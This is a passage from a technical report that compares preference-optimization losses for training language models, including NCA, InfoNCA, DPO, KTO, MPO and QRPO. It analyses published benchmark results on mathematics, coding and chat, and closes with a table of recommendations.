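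| Problems over several turns (2) | 21.9 | 26.5 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 38.9 |
| All 12 | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 59.0 |

KTO produced the best 7B model and NCA the best 70B model. The 70B model trained with NCA scored 33.3 percent on LeetCode and 32.6 percent on TheoremQA, the project's headline results, and its overall average was two points above GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The 70B columns have no DPO entry because that run failed.

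Some of the improvement comes from the data. The supervised stage used only single-turn solutions, whereas the preference stage included whole conversations with feedback, and Yuan and colleagues partly credit those conversations for better scores on multi-turn problems. On the ten single-turn tests, the 7B averages are 51.4 for the starting model, 48.1 for DPO, 52.3 for KTO and 51.7 for NCA. Counting only these tests reduces NCA's gain at 7B from 1.6 points to 0.3. At 70B, NCA's gain remains 1.7 points, but KTO's disappears.

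The evidence for NCA is stronger in mathematics than in coding. NCA raised the mathematics average at both model sizes, but it lowered the 7B model's coding average by 1.5 points and its LeetCode score from 20.0 to 14.4. At 70B, NCA improved HumanEval, left LeetCode unchanged and lowered MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The coding results do support avoiding DPO at these settings, since it lowered the 7B model's LeetCode score to 8.3.

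Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop in performance after DPO to the small number of correct answers. When training makes a correct solution to a mathematics problem less likely, a wrong one probably becomes more likely, so they think training for reasoning should raise the likelihood of the chosen response, as KTO and NCA did in the team's 7B runs.

This hypothesis fits the 7B scores, but the three losses also differ in other ways, such as how strongly they lower the probability of wrong answers. The evidence also isn't independent of the UltraInteract experiment, because the two papers share authors and the two 7B experiments used the same preference data and settings.

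### Light-R1 and correct answers from a stronger model

*Light-R1* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Qihoo 360, used NCA to train a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. The team first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 76,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and then on about 3,000 of the hardest problems. They used NCA in the third stage but call that stage DPO, so someone skimming the results could easily mistake them for evidence about the DPO loss.

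Wen and colleagues used correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 as the chosen responses and wrong solutions by the model they were training as the rejected ones. Some of the rejected solutions were over 32,000 tokens long. They had often used the model's own answers for both responses in a pair, but a model can't supply many correct solutions to problems it rarely solves, and for hard mathematics they got better results with correct answers from a stronger model.

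The table gives the score after each stage. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.6 | 13.6 | 48.8 |
| After 76,000 worked solutions | 69.0 | 57.4 | 64.3 |
| After 3,000 hard problems | 73.0 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| After NCA | 75.8 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| After merging models | 76.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 |

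NCA raised the score by 2.8 points on AIME 2024 and lowered it by 0.9 on AIME 2025, an average gain of about one point. Wen and colleagues averaged many attempts at each problem and found that scores measured this way still vary by around one point, which is about the size of the average gain.

For the last row of the table, Wen and colleagues combined the weights of three models: the one from before the NCA stage, the one from after it, and a variant whose training data had accidentally lost some formatting tokens. This added 0.8 and 1.2 points on the two competitions, so the final score of 76.6 is not the result of NCA alone.

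The experiment didn't compare NCA with DPO's loss or more supervised fine-tuning on the same model, so it can't rank NCA against either. The correct and incorrect solutions in each pair also come from different models, so a policy can lower the loss partly by learning differences in style. The earlier fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions probably reduced those differences, since it had already taught the model to write in a similar way.

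### NCA on all pairs and on selected pairs

In 2026, Wu and colleagues, most of whom work at Baidu, reused the Light-R1 preference data but kept only 1,659 of the 3,000 published pairs. Many of the others repeated a problem or gave the same final answer in the chosen and rejected solutions. The team added 2,475 pairs with wrong answers from a small reasoning model, for a total of 4,134.

They then trained four Qwen models with NCA at β = 0.1. The first four columns of numbers are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks. SAGE is their method for choosing pairs during training, and the random subset contains as many pairs as SAGE chooses.

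| Model | Start | NCA, random subset | NCA, all pairs | NCA, pairs chosen by SAGE | Gain from all pairs | Same gain without AIME and AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.5 | 35.4 | 36.0 | 37.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1 | 43.9 | 46.0 | 47.7 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 59.0 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.8 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.8 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

NCA on all the pairs raised every model's average across the eight benchmarks, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Much of this gain comes from two small competitions, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40. One extra AIME problem moves the average by 0.4 points. The 7B model gained the equivalent of three problems on the two competitions, which accounts for two-thirds of its total improvement. Without the competitions, the four models' gains are between 0.3 and 0.7 points.

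Wu and colleagues compared NCA with other losses only on the 1.5B model, and they didn't include DPO. In single runs, SimPO scored 36.6, NCA 36.0 and KTO 35.6. When they repeated NCA with five random seeds, it averaged 36.1 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the three losses are too close to rank.

The choice of pairs affected results more than the choice among these losses. SAGE selects pairs using the score described with NCA's loss. This score favors pairs that the current policy confidently misjudges. DeepSeek-V3 first labels how obvious the mistake is in each rejected solution, and the training program divides the data into pools that start with mostly easy pairs and become harder. Every 25 steps, the program moves to a new pool, scores its pairs with the current policy and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The share it keeps falls from the whole pool at first to 40 percent by the end.

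Pairs have to be rescored during training because their ranking changes. Wu and colleagues scored all 4,134 pairs at steps 50, 150 and 250, and the correlation between the early and late rankings was below 0.5. A pair that is useful at the start may be useless later because the model already gets it right.

Over five seeds on the 1.5B model, SAGE averaged 37.3, against 36.1 for NCA trained on all pairs. A paired test gives p ≈ 0.008, so this difference is unlikely to be chance, though each larger model was run only once. The gain also depends on which pairs the program removes. Training on a random subset of the same size left three of the four models slightly worse than before training.

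The experiments also suggest that preference pairs might help smaller models more than worked solutions do. Ten passes of supervised fine-tuning on the 76,000 Light-R1 solutions left the 1.5B and 3B models below their original scores, whereas NCA on a few thousand pairs improved both a little. Supervised fine-tuning did raise the 7B model's average score, so Wu and colleagues applied NCA to the fine-tuned version. But the fine-tuning had lowered its score on Minerva, a set of university-level problems, from 37.1 to 28.3, and NCA recovered only 1.1 points.

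### Scoring the steps of a solution

A model trained with these losses can also judge solutions written by other models. Its implicit reward can be computed for a partial response as well as a complete one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, used this to build process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Such models usually need labels for every step, which are expensive to produce.

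Let $y_{\le t}$ be the first $t$ tokens of a response. The score so far is

$$q_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t}|x)}{\mu(y_{\le t}|x)}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot|x,\,y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\Big].$$

The expectation is over all the ways the reference model could finish the response. The two sides are equal because $e^{r_\theta/\beta}$, the probability ratio for the complete response, is the ratio for the tokens so far times the ratio for the rest. The second ratio averages to one over continuations sampled from the reference model, because the policy's probabilities sum to one. This leaves the ratio for the tokens so far.

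A step's reward is the change in $q_t$ over that step. At β = 0.05, which Yuan and colleagues used, a step whose log-probability rose by 4 receives a reward of 0.2. The formula holds for any loss that uses this implicit reward, including DPO, KTO and both noise-contrastive losses. The expectation is an exponential average, so it gives extra weight to continuations with high implicit reward.

They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sample eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, and an automatic check marked each solution as right or wrong. They then trained copies of the same Llama model as judges, using DPO and NCA on pairs of solutions and KTO and cross-entropy on individual solutions. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log\sigma(r_\theta)$ for a correct solution and $-\log\sigma(-r_\theta)$ for a wrong one, the same two terms that worked best for Lin and Han.

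Each judge was tested on solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Three other models wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem. The judge scored every step, rated each solution by its worst step, and picked the highest-rated solution. The first column of numbers gives the accuracy of the picked solutions, averaged over the nine combinations of model and number of solutions. The second gives the judge's accuracy when it solved the problems itself.

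| Training loss | As a judge | As a solver |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 45.2 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |

DPO and NCA did slightly better as judges than a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which averaged 47.8. Math-Shepherd labels each step by sampling many continuations and counting how often they reach the right answer. The new method with cross-entropy needed about 39 times less computation than Math-Shepherd for data collection and training.

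DPO's good result makes sense because the judge compares only solutions to the same problem. Adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change which one wins, so the absolute level that NCA fixes doesn't help here. The one-point gap between NCA and cross-entropy is partly due to the data. When Yuan and colleagues trained with cross-entropy on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem, its average rose to 49.0.

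The solver column shows that NCA can't be relied on to protect reasoning by itself. The model lost almost ten points with NCA, though it lost more with DPO. Only KTO left the model as good a solver as before, and its gain of 1.4 points is only seven problems, which is within chance. Yuan and colleagues had chosen their settings to produce good judges, so a run aimed at solving problems might use a different β and lose less. Still, the result shows that training with NCA on pairs of a model's correct and incorrect solutions doesn't reliably improve the model.

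### InfoNCA in online training

All these experiments trained on a fixed set of responses. By 2025, many researchers were instead training reasoning models online, where the model attempts a batch of problems, a program checks the answers, and training continues on the new attempts. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared several online methods, including InfoNCA, which has rarely been tested in this setting. The paper's first author, Huayu Chen, also introduced InfoNCA.

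The experiments use InfoNCA in place of DPO because each problem had 16 attempts rather than a pair. The results table lists the method as DPO, and only the appendix explains the substitution. Each attempt's label is its reward divided by the total reward for the problem. With rewards of 0 and 1, if four of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets a label of 0.25 and each wrong one gets 0, exactly as in the original loss when α approaches zero. The printed formula uses the probability ratio where InfoNCA uses its logarithm, which is probably a slip in the notation.

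The training was unstable. Chen and colleagues tried β at 0.1, 0.02 and 0.01, added a supervised fine-tuning term to stabilize it, and reported the best result. The main methods in the comparison were:

- Rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which trains on the correct attempts and discards the others.
- GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards each attempt according to how far it is above or below the average for that problem. Dr. GRPO and DAPO are variants of it.
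- Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), the new method, which also learns from wrong attempts but uses a supervised loss.

Each method started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same 17,000 training problems. Most runs had 320 rounds of 512 problems each. GRPO and Dr. GRPO ran for more rounds because their batches took less time to collect.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
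|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.3 | 5.5 | 69.0 | 31.6 |
| RFT | 33.7 | 13.4 | 79.8 | 48.3 |
| InfoNCA with supervised term | 29.8 | 13.8 | 79.8 | 48.9 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 17.1 | 80.4 | 49.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 31.8 | 15.7 | 83.4 | 49.8 |
| DAPO | 33.1 | 18.7 | 81.6 | 51.2 |
| NFT | 32.0 | 18.3 | 83.2 | 51.7 |

InfoNCA gained 17.3 points, compared with 20.1 for NFT. It scored below every reinforcement-learning method and only 0.6 points above RFT. The supervised term trains on correct attempts, much as RFT does, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from InfoNCA's own loss.

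The small spread among the online methods is less surprising given how similar their first updates are. If four of 16 attempts at a problem are correct, InfoNCA pushes each correct attempt up with strength 0.1875 and each wrong one down with strength 0.0625, while GRPO assigns them 1.73 and −0.58. In both methods, and in NFT, the push on a correct attempt is three times as strong as the push on a wrong one. The methods therefore start in the same direction on a single problem, but they differ in how much weight they give to hard problems and in their updates after the policy has moved.

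NFT has an even closer connection to NCA. It treats the old policy as a mixture of a policy that writes only correct answers and one that writes only wrong answers. Let $c$ be the share of correct attempts at a problem, and let $u=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an attempt. The loss is

$$-\log u\ \text{ for a correct attempt,}\qquad -\log\frac{1-c\,u}{1-c}\ \text{ for a wrong one.}$$

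If a fraction $c$ of the attempts are correct, then at the optimum each correct attempt becomes $1/c$ times as likely and each wrong one has probability zero. For example, if a quarter of the attempts are correct, they become four times as likely. NCA has the same target when β = 1 and α is near zero. With $cK$ correct responses among $K$, each correct response has a soft label of $1/(cK)$, so its resting point $\log(Kw_i)$ equals $\log(1/c)$.

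In practice, NCA uses the probability of the whole response, while NFT works on individual tokens and limits the penalty on wrong attempts, which Chen and colleagues found important for good results. They reported no run with NCA, although the paper that introduced NCA proposed it as the more stable alternative to InfoNCA. Such a run would be informative because sampling from the current policy would give NCA the kind of data its derivation assumes.

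At 32 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues tested only RFT, DAPO and NFT. RFT averaged 52.8, DAPO 59.9 and NFT 59.2, so ignoring wrong attempts, as RFT does, lowered the average more than it had at 7 billion. If InfoNCA with a supervised term behaves much like RFT, it might also fall further behind in a larger model.

### The role of offline losses in 2026

Wu and colleagues divide training for reasoning into supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, an offline stage on fixed preference pairs, and optional online reinforcement learning. They place NCA in the offline stage and see it as a complement to methods such as GRPO. Online training is now a standard way to improve mathematical reasoning, partly because the model can generate solutions that are missing from a fixed dataset.

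The offline stage is also optional. Wen and colleagues used NCA for one 32-billion-parameter Light-R1 model but skipped it for their 14-billion-parameter model, which went straight from supervised fine-tuning to GRPO. GRPO raised the smaller model's AIME scores by 1.7 points for 2024 and 1.3 for 2025. Because the models and data were different, these gains can't be used to tell whether GRPO or NCA works better.

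Cost is the clearest reason to use an offline loss. Reinforcement learning for the 14-billion-parameter model took 42 hours on 128 A100 graphics cards. Wen and colleagues put the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter model, including its NCA stage, at about $1,000. That figure excludes generating the DeepSeek-R1 solutions. A developer who already has verified solutions and a record of the model's mistakes can run an NCA stage without generating anything during training.

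Wu and colleagues suggest running an offline stage before GRPO, but they didn't test the combination. It is unclear whether NCA's usual gain of about one point would remain after GRPO, or whether GRPO alone would reach the same score.

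## Choosing between these losses and other ways to use scores

A developer with several scored responses per prompt can also use losses other than InfoNCA and NCA, which reduce the scores to a ranking, split the responses into good and bad, or treat each score as a number to fit. The choice depends partly on how much the developer trusts the differences between scores. It also depends on whether the loss sets the level of each implicit reward, as NCA does, or only the differences between them. A loss that sets only differences leaves the constant $C(x)$ free, so it can't prevent all the responses from losing probability together.

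### Using only the order

The Plackett-Luce version of DPO treats a ranking as a series of choices. The policy picks the best response from all $K$, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{r_\theta(x,y_j)}}.$$

It assumes a complete and correct ranking, and each step costs as much as an InfoNCA step.

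A ranking discards the distances between scores. Scores of 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 3 give the same ranking as 9, 5, 4 and 3, and a ranking loss keeps falling as the policy separates the responses, even those that are 0.1 points apart. At α = 1, InfoNCA's target gap between the implicit rewards of the two highest-scored responses is 0.1 in the first set and 4 in the second. This advantage disappears at the default α of 0.01, where InfoNCA uses less of the data than Plackett-Luce DPO.

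Rankings can also be wrong, because raters disagree, responses are nearly tied, or a reward model makes mistakes. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, allow for this by mixing in the ranking that would give the highest loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}.$$

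Wu and colleagues prove that the worst of the $K!$ possible rankings always lists the responses from lowest to highest current implicit reward, so the program can find it by sorting the responses instead of trying every ranking.

With two responses, the robust loss resembles InfoNCA. Once the policy ranks the pair correctly, the robust loss is the DPO loss with labels of $1-\rho$ and $\rho$ instead of 1 and 0. At ρ = 0.1, it is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. InfoNCA has the same target when the scores differ by 2.2α. The robust loss uses the same labels for every pair, whereas InfoNCA's labels become more even as the scores get closer.

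Wu and colleagues report that the correction largely preserved performance with clean rankings and improved it with noisy ones, especially when the errors affected the top ranks.

### Distance from the average score

Multi-preference optimization (MPO), the method that Gupta and colleagues compared with InfoNCA on chat, splits the responses to each prompt at their average score. If $G$ is the group above the average and $p_i$ is the same predicted probability as in InfoNCA, the loss is

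$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=-\log\sum_{i\in G}p_i .$$

This requires scores accurate enough to sort responses into two groups. A weighted version, W-MPO, adds a bonus to each implicit reward in proportion to the score's distance from the average, so unusually good and bad responses count more.

Gupta and colleagues argue for this weighting because they think InfoNCA can overemphasize uninformative bad responses. We can check this using the gradients. The table shows the first push on each response in the earlier example, where the average reward is 6.25. For W-MPO, the bonus is 0.1 per point of distance, the setting that worked best in their experiments.

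| Reward | InfoNCA, α = 0.01 | InfoNCA, α = 1 | InfoNCA, α = 3.33 | Plackett-Luce DPO | MPO | W-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.75 | +0.59 | +0.22 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| 7 | −0.25 | −0.14 | +0.01 | +0.42 | +0.25 | +0.23 |
| 6 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.17 | −1.08 | −0.25 | −0.29 |

The objection is right at InfoNCA's default temperature, where the responses with rewards 6 and 3 get the same downward push, but not at α = 3.33, where the push on the response with reward 3 is three times as strong. W-MPO makes that push only 1.35 times as strong, and plain MPO doesn't distinguish between the two responses.

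The more important difference between MPO and InfoNCA is that MPO raises the response with reward 7, and the results on UltraFeedback suggest that this helps. In the table, "best against the rest" is MPO with only the highest-scored response in the good group, which is the same loss as InfoNCA with α near zero.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard, Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B |
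|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 16.9 | 12.7 | 18.5 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 15.9 | 9.7 | 14.8 |
| MPO, best against the rest | 15.2 | 17.3 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| W-MPO | 20.3 | 20.1 | 12.8 | 18.5 |

MPO beats InfoNCA by 2.5 to 3.6 points in all four columns. MPO's developers ran the comparison and don't give the temperature α in their description of the InfoNCA baseline, so a better value might have narrowed the gap.

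The evidence for the weighting itself is weaker. W-MPO leads MPO by less than two points on AlpacaEval 2, where the reported standard errors for similar models are about 1.4 points, and it has no consistent lead on Arena-Hard. The published code also multiplies the bonus by β, unlike the formula in the main text. At β = 0.01, this reduces the weight of the worst response in the example from 1.38 to 1.003. If the experiments used this code, the weighting can hardly explain W-MPO's lead.

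Gupta and colleagues also suggest that InfoNCA should match the policy's own probabilities to the soft labels, instead of the ratios of those probabilities to the reference model's. But the ratios keep the reference model in the target $\pi^*$, and matching the probabilities directly would remove it.

MPO also has weaknesses. With scores of 9, 8.5, 8.5 and 8.4, it puts three good responses in the bad group and lowers their probability without limit. It also leaves $C(x)$ free. Processing every response makes each step slower, but MPO still scored higher than DPO on Mistral 7B when both trained for the same amount of time.

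### Fitting differences between scores

Regression uses the scores more directly by training the implicit rewards to match them. As in DPO, $\log Z(x)$ cancels when the loss compares two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\Big[\big(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)-\eta\,(r_1-r_2)\Big]^2 .$$

η sets the scale of the scores, much as $1/\alpha$ does in InfoNCA. This loss belongs to the reward-aware preference optimization family, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA studied in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025). The loss assumes that differences between scores are meaningful across their whole range. With more than two responses, it compares each implicit reward with the average of the others, which also removes $Z(x)$.

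Another member of the family replaces the squared error with a KL divergence. Its gradient for $K$ responses is the softmax of the implicit rewards minus the softmax of η times the scores, which is InfoNCA's gradient with η = 1/α. The squared and KL versions therefore have the same optimal differences between implicit rewards, but they push toward them with different strengths. InfoNCA's push on a response never exceeds 1 in size, while the squared version's push grows with the error, so a faulty score far outside the normal range could dominate its gradient. In the four-response example at η = 0.3, the squared loss starts with pushes of +1.47, +0.40, −0.13 and −1.73.

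Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, arrive at a similar update from reinforcement learning. They define a response's return as its score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and use the other response's return as the baseline. In this report's notation, the push on $y_1$ is proportional to

$$\big(r_1-r_\theta(x,y_1)\big)-\big(r_2-r_\theta(x,y_2)\big),$$

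and the push on $y_2$ is the opposite. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, it has no effect. The method can train on existing responses without importance weights, and Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested it on a toy problem and on summarization.

This method suits graders that give ratings instead of preferences. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it partly because its judge model gave discrete ratings. The method also doesn't need the critic model that PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, has to train.

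### Fitting each score separately

Regression on single responses would set the level of each implicit reward, but then $Z(x)$ no longer cancels. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *MPPO* how regression can fail without a baseline for each prompt. They trained a Llama-3-8B model to make its average token probability for each response match the response's UltraFeedback score divided by ten. This model scored below the starting model on MT-bench, while their best version, which compared the top response with all the others, scored 1.54 points above it.

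This is because even mediocre responses had high targets. If a response scored 6 has an average token probability of 0.5, this loss raises it to 0.6. NCA avoids this because its soft labels depend on the other responses to the prompt, so a response with a below-average score loses probability.

Direct reward optimization (DRO) instead learns $\log Z(x)$ with a second trainable function, which makes training more complicated. Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), which Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, introduced, changes the reward so that $Z(x)$ has a known value. It replaces each score with $q(x,y)$, the share of the reference model's own responses that score no higher. If ties are rare, $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the reference model's responses, whatever the prompt. The partition function is then

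$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big),$$

and the loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}=\big[q(x,y)-\beta\log Z-r_\theta(x,y)\big]^2 .$$

At β = 0.1, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77, so a response gains probability only if it beats at least 77 percent of the reference model's responses. One that beats all of them should become ten times as likely, and one that beats half of them should become about one-fifteenth as likely.

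QRPO is better suited than NCA to training on responses from other models, because it compares each response with the reference model's output instead of with the rest of the dataset. But it requires generating and scoring additional responses before training. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 per prompt.

Estimating the original $Z(x)$ would take far more samples, about $10^{40}$ by one calculation for normally distributed rewards at β = 0.1. NCA's soft labels can't exceed 1, which limits the noise but biases NCA when $K$ is small.

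The quantile also discards how much better one response is than another. Like a ranking, it keeps only their order. When rewards take only a few values, such as pass or fail, the formula for $Z$ doesn't hold and QRPO needs a separate estimate.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, which fits score differences with the squared loss above. They trained 225 models per method. The chat columns show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column shows the average share of LeetCode tests passed. Magpie-Air is a chat dataset with responses from a stronger model.

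| Training | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

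QRPO had or tied for the highest score in every column, though most of its leads over the second-best method were small. REBEL's results are more relevant to InfoNCA because REBEL also uses the sizes of score differences. It did no better than DPO on chat and did worse on coding, so keeping the sizes of the scores doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Matrenok and colleagues also found that the implicit rewards of QRPO and REBEL depended less on response length than those of DPO and SimPO. They suggest that turning scores into preferences discards the length correction built into their reward model. But the Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback probably still wrote long answers, since its raw win rate was 65.6 percent, almost 16 points above its length-corrected rate. Matrenok and colleagues didn't test InfoNCA or NCA.

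### Good or bad labels only

Many products collect a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer, with no second answer to the same prompt. KTO can train on this feedback directly. Its loss for one response is

$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(r_\theta-z_0)\big]\ \text{ if the label is good,}\qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma(r_\theta-z_0)\ \text{ if it is bad.}$$

KTO's baseline $z_0$ is a running estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, multiplied by β. KTO uses it in place of $\log Z(x)$, so its optimum is not $\pi^*$, the target of InfoNCA and NCA. KTO assumes that "good" means roughly the same thing for every prompt.

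The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people feel losses more strongly than gains. But the usual settings don't include this asymmetry. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1 as the default for both weights, so a developer who wants bad responses to count more has to raise $\lambda_U$.

The weights can also compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90 percent of the good responses and found that a Llama-7B model trained on the rest could still match or exceed one trained with DPO on the full data. But Guo and colleagues found limits to KTO when they removed 99 percent.

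NCA evaluates each response separately, but it can't directly use good-or-bad labels when each prompt has only one response. The soft label $w_i$ is then always 1, so the resting point $\log(Kw_i)$ is $\log 1 = 0$. The loss therefore keeps the response at its reference probability, whatever its label.

A developer can't tell from one label how often the reference model answers that prompt well. With α near zero, a good response should become $1/c$ times as likely, where $c$ is the share of the model's responses to the prompt that are good. If $c$ is 0.9, that is an increase of 11 percent, but if $c$ is 0.1, it is a tenfold increase. The developer could estimate a single $c$ from the whole dataset, but this would push good answers too far on easy prompts and not far enough on hard ones.

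NCA can use binary labels if each prompt has several responses and the labels differ. If all the labels for a prompt are the same, the soft labels are equal and NCA learns nothing from that prompt, but KTO still learns from it. For scored data, KTO requires a cut-off between good and bad, which discards most of the detail in the scores.

### Scoring new responses during training

All these losses can train on a fixed dataset. If a program or reward model can score new responses, online reinforcement learning can also find answers better than any in the data and correct mistakes the policy has recently started to make.

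An online method also corrects a drift toward responses that the dataset doesn't contain. In the earlier example with data on only B and C, NCA left the worst response, A, with a probability of 0.69. An online method would generate A in about two-thirds of its attempts, give it the lowest reward and lower its probability.

Developers can get part of this benefit by training in rounds. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MPO on its own responses. One round on all the prompts gave a length-corrected win rate of 49.0 on AlpacaEval 2. Dividing the prompts among three rounds, and generating new responses with the latest model each time, gave 53.8. For Mistral 7B, the same change raised the rate from 28.2 to 33.4.

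Sampling new responses from the reference model doesn't always help. When Matrenok and colleagues trained with QRPO at β = 0.1, these responses worked better than existing ones from a stronger model. At β = 0.003, which lets the trained model move much further from the reference model, the existing responses gave the best results.

InfoNCA can also run online. Sun and colleagues report that the online version of their KL loss, which has the same gradient as InfoNCA, outperformed existing algorithms. In the mathematics comparison, however, online InfoNCA needed a supervised term and scored below every reinforcement-learning method. One possible reason for the difference is that Sun and colleagues used graded rewards, while the mathematics runs only marked answers right or wrong. The squared version of Sun and colleagues' loss, applied to new samples, is equivalent to RLOO, a reinforcement-learning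 method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

Online training needs a score for every new response, so it is most practical when scoring is cheap and accurate. If the scores come from people or an expensive grader, a fixed dataset may be the only affordable option.

### Matching the loss to the data, task and problem

Chen and colleagues recommend NCA when good answers are rare and the policy should stay close to those in the data, as in mathematics and coding. They suggest DPO for tasks such as summarization and role-playing, where the data contain people's preferences between answers but no single correct answer. They think DPO relies more on the model's ability to generalize. They also suggest trying NCA when DPO training is unstable.

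Later results support part of this advice. Pairwise NCA has usually beaten DPO on mathematics, but its coding results are mixed. On instruction following, NCA did better than DPO when a program could check the response, and the two were close on open-ended chat.

The table combines this advice with the other comparisons. "Direct" means that researchers trained the same model with the listed methods.

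| Situation | Try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | | |
| Several scores per prompt, with reliable differences | InfoNCA or NCA, with α about the size of the grader's errors | Inferred from the losses |
| Several scores per prompt, reliable only as above or below average | MPO | Direct, against InfoNCA and DPO on chat |
| A ranking without scores | Plackett-Luce DPO, or its robust version if the ranking is noisy | Direct only between the two versions |
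| One scored response per prompt, and a way to score new ones | QRPO | Direct against DPO, SimPO and REBEL, but not InfoNCA or NCA |
| Separate good and bad labels | KTO or PRO | Direct between the two on one model |
| A cheap, accurate check for new responses | Online reinforcement learning | Direct against online InfoNCA, but not offline NCA |
| **Task** | | |
| Mathematics with right and wrong solutions | Pairwise NCA or KTO | Direct against DPO on several models |
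| Coding with right and wrong solutions | Pairwise NCA, checked against the starting model | Direct, but NCA made one 7B model worse |
| Instructions a program can check | NCA or PRO | Direct against DPO on one model |
| Open-ended chat with one pair per prompt | DPO or SimPO | Direct between DPO and NCA, with a small difference |
| **Problem during training** | | |
| Good responses lose probability under DPO | NCA or PRO, or remove very similar pairs | Direct for each remedy against DPO, but not for removing pairs against NCA |
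| DPO collapses at some settings | Pairwise NCA | Direct, in a search over settings on UltraFeedback |
| Answers get longer but not better | PRO or NCA | Direct against DPO on one model |
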